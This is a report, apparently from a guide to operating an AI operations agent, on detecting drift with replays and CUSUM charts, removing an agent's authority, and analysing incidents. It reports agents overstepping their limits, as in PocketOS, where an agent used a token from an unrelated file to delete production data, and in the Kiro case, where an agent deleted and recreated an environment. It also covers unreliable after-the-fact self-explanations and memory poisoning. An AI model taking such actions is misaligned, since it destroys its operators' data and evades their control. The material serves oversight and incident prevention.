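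| The format check accepts a release that can't read the data | Request a forbidden rollback in staging every week | Block all rollbacks |

Unlike the loss, these conditions are recoverable, so the team can set an ordinary objective for them. It might require a person to respond to each condition within an hour, and report the total hours the conditions lasted each month. If the agent's account had permission to delete volumes for six hours and nothing was lost, the team should still find out how it got that permission.

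### What makes an agent drift

An agent's reversal rate can rise even if nobody at the shop has changed its code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that new model versions from the provider, edited prompts, and changes to the documents a system retrieves can all alter behaviour without any visible change in the application's code. For the shop, these documents include runbooks.

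The infrastructure that runs a model can also change while the model's name stays the same. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that this affected about 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine load-balancing change, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Two other bugs overlapped with it, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. The company's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, a month after the error began.

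In spring 2026 the causes were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The agent became forgetful and chose odd tools. The fix came on 10 April.
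- On 16 April, it added a prompt instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

These changes affected Claude Code and the company's kit for building agents, but not direct requests to the model. An operator who recorded only the model's name would have seen no change in any of the three cases.

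Memory is another cause of deterioration. The shop's agent starts each alert afresh, but if the team let it keep notes, a note such as "restarting payment fixes slow checkout" might influence hundreds of later cases. Zhao and colleagues found no report of a memory system that reliably expires old entries or admits only those supported by a verified outcome. *Many Steps into One* (2026) adds that attackers can use shared memory to plant false information.

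Finally, a change in the mix of incidents can raise the reversal rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose engineers reverse 0.5% of the agent's routine changes and 5.5% of its hard ones. If one change in ten is hard, the overall rate is 1%. If a busy season raises the share of hard changes to four in ten, the rate rises to 2.5%, although the agent is no worse at either kind. The shop may still want to reduce the agent's authority, but rolling back its prompt would not help.

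### How much behaviour changes between versions and runs

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier measurements. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version twice, and the answers disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, which the provider can reassign to new versions. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. None of the studies in the summary reports the smallest change its method could detect.

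Even a dated model version may not be stable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on one dated version of GPT-4o. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model's name were the same, and consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. This is only one case, though, and eight exact zeros could also result from a fault in the test.

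*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) replayed fixed programming requests across versions of Claude. Responses to requests for database queries and login functions stayed stable, but responses to requests for structured data often changed. One version wrapped its output in extra fields, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Such changes matter to the shop because its tools expect arguments in an exact format. One model passed every test for a database function one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a change in infrastructure, but with so few repetitions, ordinary variation between runs could explain it.

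That variation can be large. Yagubyan measured how an unchanged agent's behavior varied between runs and found that about 60% of the differences began in the first two steps. Groups of runs with very similar tool sequences were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. Yagubyan therefore suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with a reference run. Vague tasks also produced more varied runs, so difficult requests, rather than inconsistency itself, may explain some of the link between consistency and correctness.

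*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested whether disagreement between runs predicts failure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74, while the models' stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Disagreement is good enough to choose which cases an engineer should read first, but too weak to decide whether the agent keeps a permission.

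The shop can replay its forty recorded incidents to separate drift from ordinary variation. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the share of fixed cases whose outcome changes between two versions, where an outcome might be "acts", "calls an engineer" or "declines". If nine of the forty outcomes change after a prompt edit, drift is 22.5%. The team should also run the old prompt twice. If three outcomes differ between those runs, ordinary variation accounts for about a third of the change, and with only forty cases the rest might still be chance. *RADE* points out that a change may be an improvement and that the statistic doesn't count changes within one outcome. An agent that still acts but now rolls back the wrong service would score zero drift, so the team also has to check correctness.

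### Testing for a rise, one change at a time

If an agent gets worse in the first week of the month, comparing reversal rates only at month's end delays detection. With a sequential test, operators can update the evidence after every change and stop as soon as there is enough to reach a conclusion. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that operators should monitor language models this way, as factories monitor production. The article is an invited discussion and reports no experiment, but sequential testing is decades old.

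Suppose the normal reversal rate is 1% and the team wants to detect a rise to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the rise. In the test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, each change moves a score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at 3% than at 1%:

- A reversal adds ln(0.03 / 0.01) ≈ 1.10.
- A change that stands adds ln(0.97 / 0.99) ≈ −0.02.
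- The alarm goes off at ln(0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 2.77.
- The test ends without an alarm at ln(0.20 / 0.95) ≈ −1.56.

Three reversals in the first 28 changes set off the alarm, and 77 changes without a reversal end the test. If the rate is already 3% when the test starts, the average number of changes it takes is about

(0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56) / (0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.0204) ≈ 145

or a little over two days at 2,000 changes a month. The true average is somewhat higher, because the last reversal usually takes the score well past the limit. At thirty changes a week, the test would take almost five weeks.

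The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test. When nothing is wrong, a test lasts about 145 changes, so the shop would start a new one roughly every two days and get a false alarm about every six weeks.

A rise can also begin in the middle of a test, after a long good run has pushed the score down. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

score = max(0, previous score + 1.10 or − 0.02)

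Hospitals use such charts to monitor surgeons, who also produce a slow stream of results that are either good or bad. As *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, explains, the floor at zero lets the chart detect a deterioration quickly even after a series of successes. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the choice of alarm level as a balance between the average time to a false alarm and the average time to a correct one. For the shop, the approximate figures are:

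| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 770 changes (12 days) | 110 changes (under 2 days) |
| 3 | 2,800 changes (6 weeks) | 190 changes (3 days) |
| 4 | 8,400 changes (4 months) | 260 changes (4 days) |

Each step up makes false alarms about three times rarer but delays detection by only about a day.

The chart can also adjust for the mix of incidents. The surgical version gives each patient an expected risk, and the shop can do the same for each kind of change. With the rates from the busy season, a hard change that stands would lower the score about ten times as much as a routine change that stands, while a reversed hard change would raise it slightly less than a reversed routine one. A month with many hard incidents would then cause fewer false alarms.

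The calculation treats reversals as independent, but Xie stresses that successive interactions with a language model often aren't. If one misread graph leads to four bad changes in ten minutes, the chart will raise an alert because of a single mistake. The team should then count the incident once in the chart, though all four changes still use up the error budget. The chart also relies on the team knowing promptly whether a change was good. If engineers usually discover a bad change after a day, detection takes a day longer.

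*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM within single runs, scoring how unusual each part of an agent's behaviour is. The method learns what is normal from successful runs alone, so it suits teams with few recorded failures.

### Failures too rare to count

A sequential test takes longer when the failure is rarer. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 1,470 changes with the same error probabilities, or about three weeks at 2,000 changes a month. At thirty changes a week, it would take nearly a year. In both examples, four or five failures occur on average before the test ends, so a shop that relied on it to detect deleted order volumes would have to lose its orders several times before the test raised an alert.

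For severe failures, the team can count an earlier and more frequent event, such as the dangerous rollbacks that the agent requests and the format check rejects. If these rise from 2% to 6% of rollback requests, the agent or its information has become worse, even though no customer has noticed. A low count is still only weak evidence of safety, as with clean test runs under the 3/n rule, because the agent may not have met the situation in which it would fail.

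### From an alarm to less authority

The team should agree on its responses before the first alarm, because an agent that saves engineers many hours will have defenders. The shop's rules might be these (invented):

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Any new model, prompt, tool description or runbook | Replay the fixed cases before the new version acts alone |
| CUSUM score of 2 | Replay the fixed cases the same day and read the reversed changes |
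| CUSUM score of 4, or four reversals in 24 hours | Move the affected tool from L4 to L3, so that an engineer approves each change |
| Monthly budget used up, or missing telemetry | Pause all changes and return the agent to shadow mode |
| The current version fails cases that the previous one passed | Roll back the agent itself |

Zhao and colleagues recommend watching for increases in human overrides, rollbacks and investigation costs, and for incidents outside the approved range. If unsupported actions rise, they would return the agent to shadow mode until it passes replays and a canary again. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter about new models from a provider. It requires suspending the agent immediately, discarding the old record of normal behaviour and reinstating the agent only after a new validation, with no exceptions for the first two risk tiers. Discarding the old record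 makes sense, since comparing a new model with its predecessor's behaviour can cause false alarms or hide real problems. But the rule depends on knowing that the model has changed, so the shop also needs to replay a few cases every day to catch unannounced changes.

A small replay finds only large changes. The team would need about 1,770 independent runs of each version to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87% with the error probabilities used for the canary. With 100 runs of each, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 75% or lower. This may be why Anthropic's first tests missed the harm from its 25-word limit. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, removes lines one at a time to measure their effects, and introduces risky changes gradually. The shop can't afford thousands of runs, but its replay can still catch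 a wrong format, a forbidden command or a skipped check.

Rolling back the agent means restoring the model, prompt, tool definitions and runbooks as one set, because nobody has tested the old prompt with the new tools. If the provider has changed or withdrawn the old model, a full rollback is impossible, and the team can only lower the agent's authority or switch to another model that has passed the same tests.

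How early to respond depends on how much work a false alarm creates. At 24,000 changes a year, an alarm level of 3 produces about nine false alarms and a level of 4 about three. If each false alarm puts the agent's scaling under approval for two days, engineers have to approve about 130 changes, which takes about 11 hours at five minutes each. The higher level therefore saves about 66 hours a year, but the agent makes about 70 more changes before the team detects a real rise, with one or two more reversals. That delay is acceptable when the changes are small and reversible.

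That threshold would be a bad choice for rollbacks, since a single mistake could stop checkout from reading orders. For rollbacks, the team should respond to the first reversal, even though this will sometimes put a sound agent under supervision unnecessarily. These false alarms would be manageable because rollbacks are few. Applying the same rule to all 2,000 changes would raise an alarm about every day and a half even if the agent were meeting its target, and engineers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

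## Responding to incidents and feeding them back into the analysis

Putting a tool back under supervision is enough while the agent's bad changes are small and reversible. If the agent has deleted data or stopped a service, engineers have to repair the damage, work out how it happened and correct the analysis that failed to prevent it.

### Looking ahead and looking back

Proactive analysis and reactive response answer different questions and miss different things:

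| | Proactive analysis | Reactive response |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How could the agent cause a loss? | What happened, how can we restore the service, and why was it possible? |
| Evidence | Permissions, designs, tests, other companies' incidents | The trajectory, the provider's audit log, the state of the system, people's accounts |
| Timing | Before release and at every material change | From the first sign of trouble, with the analysis in the following days |
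| Cost | Engineers' hours, whether or not anything would have gone wrong | The loss itself, plus urgent work by everyone available |
| Typical blind spot | Failures that nobody imagined | Failures that haven't happened yet |
| Output | Ranked failure modes, tests, limits and signals | A working service, an account of the causes and corrections to the analysis |

The shop needs to plan for failures before they happen, because losing its orders even once would be too damaging. Teams still overlook some failures when they plan, as the hospital teams in Shebl and colleagues' study did, so they also need to learn from incidents. An incident provides facts that a team can only estimate in a worksheet, such as how long a restore takes when customers are already calling.

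### Stop the agent first

If the shop's agent does serious damage, the engineers should respond in this order:

1. **Stop the agent.** The on-call engineer ends the current run and disconnects the agent from the monitoring system. Otherwise the damage will trigger new alerts, and each alert will start the agent again.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** The engineer withdraws the agent's permissions and cancels every token that it could have read. Ending the run isn't enough, because a container that the agent has already started will keep working.
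3. **Preserve the trajectory.** Someone copies the trajectory, the provider's audit log and the agent's files to storage that nobody edits. A restart can erase whatever was only in memory.
4. **Restore the service.** The engineers cancel any pending deletion before the hold runs out. They restore backups to a new volume, in case the provider can still recover the old one, and they work without the agent.
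5. **Establish the causes.** This can wait until customers can order again.

The first three steps should take minutes. If checkout is down, one engineer can copy the records while another begins the repair. Revoking a token can cause a second outage if other programs use it, as the shop's maintenance script once did, so the inventory should list every program that uses each token. The engineers also need to check the agent's ledger for unfinished repairs.

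The evidence for this order is thin, so it rests mostly on reasoning. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He works for Railway, a cloud provider whose customers use many agents, but he gives no figures. In an industry survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that detecting and responding to agents' security incidents took hours or even days, which is a long time to leave an agent running.

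### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to him, it happened like this:

1. The agent, which ran in the coding program Cursor on the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging.
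2. It encountered credentials that didn't match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation.
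5. Nine seconds was all it took to delete the production data, along with the backups on the same volume.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

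Abdelwahab published Railway's reply a few days later. It confirms the central facts but differs on some important points:

| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| The request | One call deleted the volume with no confirmation | Agrees; the same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours |
| The token | Every Railway token has full access, and customers can't restrict it | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account, and Railway hadn't made the choice obvious |
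| The backups | They were on the deleted volume and disappeared with it | The deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere |
| The data | Three months of records were missing | Railway recovered the database, and the customer has all its data |

Crane wrote his account before the data was recovered. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered it, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. The data loss therefore seems to have been temporary, though the incident still caused an outage and manual work.

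The staging task, the mismatched credentials, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds still come from Crane's account. Railway could see the request but presumably not the agent's session. Crane's post includes the command and the agent's later explanation, but not the trajectory. Crane doesn't mention whether anyone had set Cursor to run commands without asking, which matters a great deal for prevention.

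Early errors about the case still circulate. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover recent data, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, dates the incident to Friday, 25 April, but that Friday was the 24th, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

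### What the agent's confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as proof that the agent knowingly broke its rules. But a language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, from what is in its context. By then the context included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question. The model can produce a plausible reason from that material even if that reason had nothing to do with the original command.

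The confession, as Crane quotes it, never mentions the token, which the agent took from an unrelated file and needed for the deletion. The system rule it cites forbids destructive commands in git, the version-control program, but the deletion was a request to Railway, so the rule applied only by analogy. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also urges caution about details that come from the chatbot.

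The agent's explanation can still suggest what to investigate. The trajectory would show whether the agent ever looked up which environment the volume belonged to. A team could also recreate the situation with a simulated provider that records deletions without carrying them out. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 12 of 50 runs, but in none of 50 when the volume's name includes "production" (invented figures). The team could then conclude from the agent's behaviour, rather than its explanation, that confusion about the environment probably contributed.

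### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Less is public about an AWS outage in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report, in which four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. The newspaper also reported that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

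Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it. A spokesperson said the region was one of the two in mainland China, a description that makes the outage sound larger than "one of 39" does. The company told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

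A spokesperson called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, which concedes that they were, so the dispute is mainly about what to call the cause. In its public reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. Anonymous sources are therefore still the only basis for the 13-hour figure and the reported decision to delete and recreate.

The report also described a second outage, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

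### Why "agent error or user error" is a poor question

"User error" and "agent error" both fit the AWS outage. If the reports are right, Kiro chose a destructive repair, someone had given the engineer too much access, and nobody had to approve the change. Correcting any one of the three might have prevented the outage. A team that blames the user may retrain the engineer, and one that blames the agent may switch models, but in either case the next agent could get the same access without a review. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production, which adds a missing check regardless of who was to blame.

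People had the same argument about PocketOS. Information Age reports that critics on social media said the company had given its agent too much access, and that Crane answered that the agent had found the access by itself. Both claims can be true. The question of responsibility matters for contracts and compensation, but settling it doesn't help an engineer decide which token to restrict.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call the search for a single culprit "root cause seduction". According to the notes, this search gives an illusion of control, but people fix only the symptoms, so the same accident keeps happening. The notes treat human error as a symptom of a system that needs redesigning. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, similarly attributes recurring harm in hospitals partly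 to analyses that focus on front-line staff's errors.

An overly broad role is dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says. But the risk also depends on how often the role's user takes destructive actions, and an agent may take them far more often than an experienced engineer. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, and the news reports contain no counts that could show whether they are.

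Pressure to use the tools may matter too. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* mentions a reported goal of having 80% of developers use AI for coding at least once a week. Nobody has shown that this goal influenced this engineer, but an investigator should ask whether it did. Quinn's opinion piece *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) argues that a company with a healthy engineering culture would accept that the tool contributed and explain what it is changing.

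### PocketOS through CAST

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. It uses the same losses, hazards, constraints and control structure, but the analyst asks why the controls didn't prevent the accident. The analyst starts with the physical process or software and works upwards, recording each controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the mistaken beliefs behind them, and the context that made those beliefs reasonable.

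The MIT notes illustrate this with Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway, one that was too short, in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. An investigation could have stopped at the pilots, who didn't check their compass heading against the runway. But their airport chart didn't show the current taxi route, and the airline hadn't passed on a notice about the changes. A single tired controller was handling both tower and radar, and believed the pilots had reached the right runway.

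The PocketOS incident is better suited to outside analysis than the AWS outage, because both PocketOS and its provider have published accounts. The loss was that PocketOS's customers could not access their records. The hazard was that a program doing a routine task could delete production data. The constraint might be that no single request may destroy production data and its backups before a person can intervene.

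| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Mistaken belief | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Finish the staging task without touching production | Deleted the volume | The deletion would affect only staging (the agent's own explanation) | It could read the token, and the volume's identifier didn't show the environment |
| PocketOS | Limit what the agent can reach, and keep usable backups | Left a powerful token in a readable file; its newest usable backup was three months old | The token was suitable only for managing domains | Railway gave no clear warning when PocketOS created the token |
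| Cursor | Hold back destructive commands until someone approves | Let the command run | Unknown | Crane says Cursor advertises this kind of protection; the settings in use are unknown |
| Railway | Carry out requests without exposing data to needless risk | Deleted the volume at once and made its backups look unavailable | An authenticated request is a deliberate one | It had designed the interface for scripts and engineers |

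The last two columns show where feedback was missing. PocketOS had no clear sign of what the token could do. The agent didn't check which environment the volume belonged to, and Railway had no way to distinguish an intended deletion from a mistaken one. Cursor's row is the emptiest because Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

The analyst also looks for changes over time. Railway designed its interface for scripts, whose authors decide in advance what to delete, but customers later let agents use it too. Abdelwahab acknowledges that this stretches the original assumptions. Railway now delays deletions through the interface by 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups. He says the problem "can't happen moving forward", but the delay has the same weaknesses as the shop's seven-day hold. It can end before anyone notices the deletion, and it doesn't prevent overwriting.

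The extra work of CAST may be most useful for finding causes like these, far from the event. In *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, Barroso (2025) compares CAST with an ordinary root cause analysis of an incident at Google Maps. A new set of census data had correct city names for 44 states and wrong ones for six. The ordinary analysis identified inadequate evaluation tools and a poor sample of states as the causes, and its improvement plan covered only those. CAST also revealed that program managers had assumed the data was uniform across states, and that unclear responsibilities had delayed the fix, so its plan covered incident response too. Barroso considers the lessons from CAST far better, but this is one incident, and the CAST analysis came second and could build on the first.

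### What could have caught each case

A third incident belongs in the comparison. In March 2026 Amazon disputed a report that AI-written code had caused outages in its online store. It said that one incident did involve an AI tool: an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread too far. For each case, a team could have prepared something in advance:

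| Case | Worksheet row | Test | Limit | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent uses a token it finds | Make its own login fail while another token is within reach | No readable tokens, delayed deletion, isolated backups | A token in use by a program that shouldn't have it |
| AWS Cost Explorer | The agent replaces an environment instead of repairing it | Give it a small fault and permission to delete | A narrower role, a second person's approval | A plan that deletes production resources |
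| Amazon's store | An engineer follows advice from an outdated page | Plant an obsolete instruction in the documents | Release each change to a small part of production first | The page's age, shown beside the advice |

Anyone can write such a table after reading the news. The shop's checklist includes deleting a volume, but its team wrote that row after the PocketOS incident became public, so the row doesn't show that the method would have predicted it. A fairer test is what a team could have known the day before the incident. According to Crane, Railway's documentation already stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Bryan and colleagues had listed incorrect permissions as a failure mode in 2025. PocketOS could also have tested the token by trying to delete an empty volume with it. Nobody could have known that this row, out of perhaps a dozen, would be the one that mattered that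 month.

Some entries in the table might not have worked. At PocketOS, no engineer could have reacted to a signal within nine seconds, so only a limit, a delay or a separate backup would have helped. Public accounts of the AWS outage don't break down the 13 hours into time spent noticing, deciding and rebuilding, so it is impossible to tell whether an earlier alert would have shortened the outage.

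### What incident collections can show

A team can learn from many more cases in public collections. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026) describes one by Cyera, a data security vendor. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, used a language model to clean and sort them, and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they considered verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm in production without an outside attacker.

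The figure of 188 is a vendor's count, and readers can't easily reproduce it. The three published categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, or 218 in all, which matches neither total. Some cases come from a single user's bug report, and others, such as stranded robotaxis, have little to do with the cloud. Three cases each involve a bill of $47,000, which could be coincidence or one story counted three times. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, a month after Crane had reported its recovery.

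Even a perfect list of reports wouldn't give a failure rate, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses of agents × failures per use × share of failures reported

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They plausibly link the rise to the spread of coding agents, but nobody counted the tasks that agents completed safely in the same months. If companies used agents five times as much and became twice as likely to report failures, reports would rise tenfold with no change in the agents' reliability.

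Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be reported than others. The collection has 65 cases of deleted data or code and 23 of silently corrupted results. People notice a missing database within minutes, while a wrong figure may go unnoticed for years, so the ratio is weak evidence of which is more common. Halamish and Tokarev expect companies to conceal many leaks and permission failures. Repeated coverage doesn't add evidence, since dozens of articles about PocketOS may all depend on Crane's post.

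Surveys reach companies that never publish their incidents, but they have a similar limitation. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. This figure doesn't measure how often agents' actions lead to incidents, because a company with one incident in a million actions counts the same as a company with one in ten.

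The shop can still use the collections to find failure modes it missed and to see how severe they can become. To score occurrence, it needs its own figures, such as reversals per 2,000 changes.

### Changing the worksheet, the tests and the alerts

In this invented example, the shop's team reads about PocketOS while its own agent is running. An engineer searches everything the agent can read and finds a token in a comment in the catalogue's configuration. A former colleague created the token to manage web domains, but it can also delete volumes. The hourly check for dangerous permissions had missed the token because the check covered only accounts the team knew the agent could use.

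Cancelling the token takes a minute, but the next forgotten token would cause the same problem. The team therefore changes each part of its analysis:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The token that the team gave the agent | Every token in any text or file that the agent can read |
| Worksheet | The agent starts a container that deletes a volume | A new row: the agent uses a token it finds. Severity 10, so the agent loses write access until the team completes the action |
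| Limits | The agent's own account can't delete volumes | A program also removes tokens from text before the agent reads it, and all tokens expire within a day |
| Tests | A full disk, an urgent alert and a volume that looks safe to delete | The same case, but the agent's login fails and a decoy token is in the configuration |
| Alerts | Changes by the agent's account that match no step in a trajectory | Any attempt to use the decoy, from any account |

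A decoy token looks real but grants no access, and the provider alerts an engineer whenever someone tries it. It costs almost nothing and should cause few false alarms because no legitimate program has a reason to use it. The team also runs the new test on the old setup. If the old setup passes every time, the test doesn't reproduce the danger and needs more work.

A real incident also provides evidence about occurrence, though less than people tend to think just after it happens. The worksheet's occurrence score for cutting checkout on old metrics meant one case in 780 alerts. At that rate, the chance of at least one case in the agent's first 100 alerts would be about 12%, so the score could still be right after one incident. The chance of two or more would be under 1%, so a second case would justify raising the score. A single incident can justify raising the severity score, however, because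 it can prove that the effect is worse than the team assumed.

The shop should do this work even when an incident hasn't harmed customers. Amazon says it reviews incidents through its Correction of Error process regardless of their effect on customers. A deletion request that the provider rejected deserves the same analysis as one that succeeded, because only the limit stopped the deletion.

Before the team closes an action, someone other than the owner of the change repeats the test. The recreated incident then joins the fixed cases that the team replays for every new model or prompt. The team should occasionally vary the incident's details, such as the service involved or the file that contains the token, so that it remains a fair test. The team should also merge rows that share a cause and remove alerts that never lead to action, so that the worksheet doesn't grow too long over the years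 for people to read in full.
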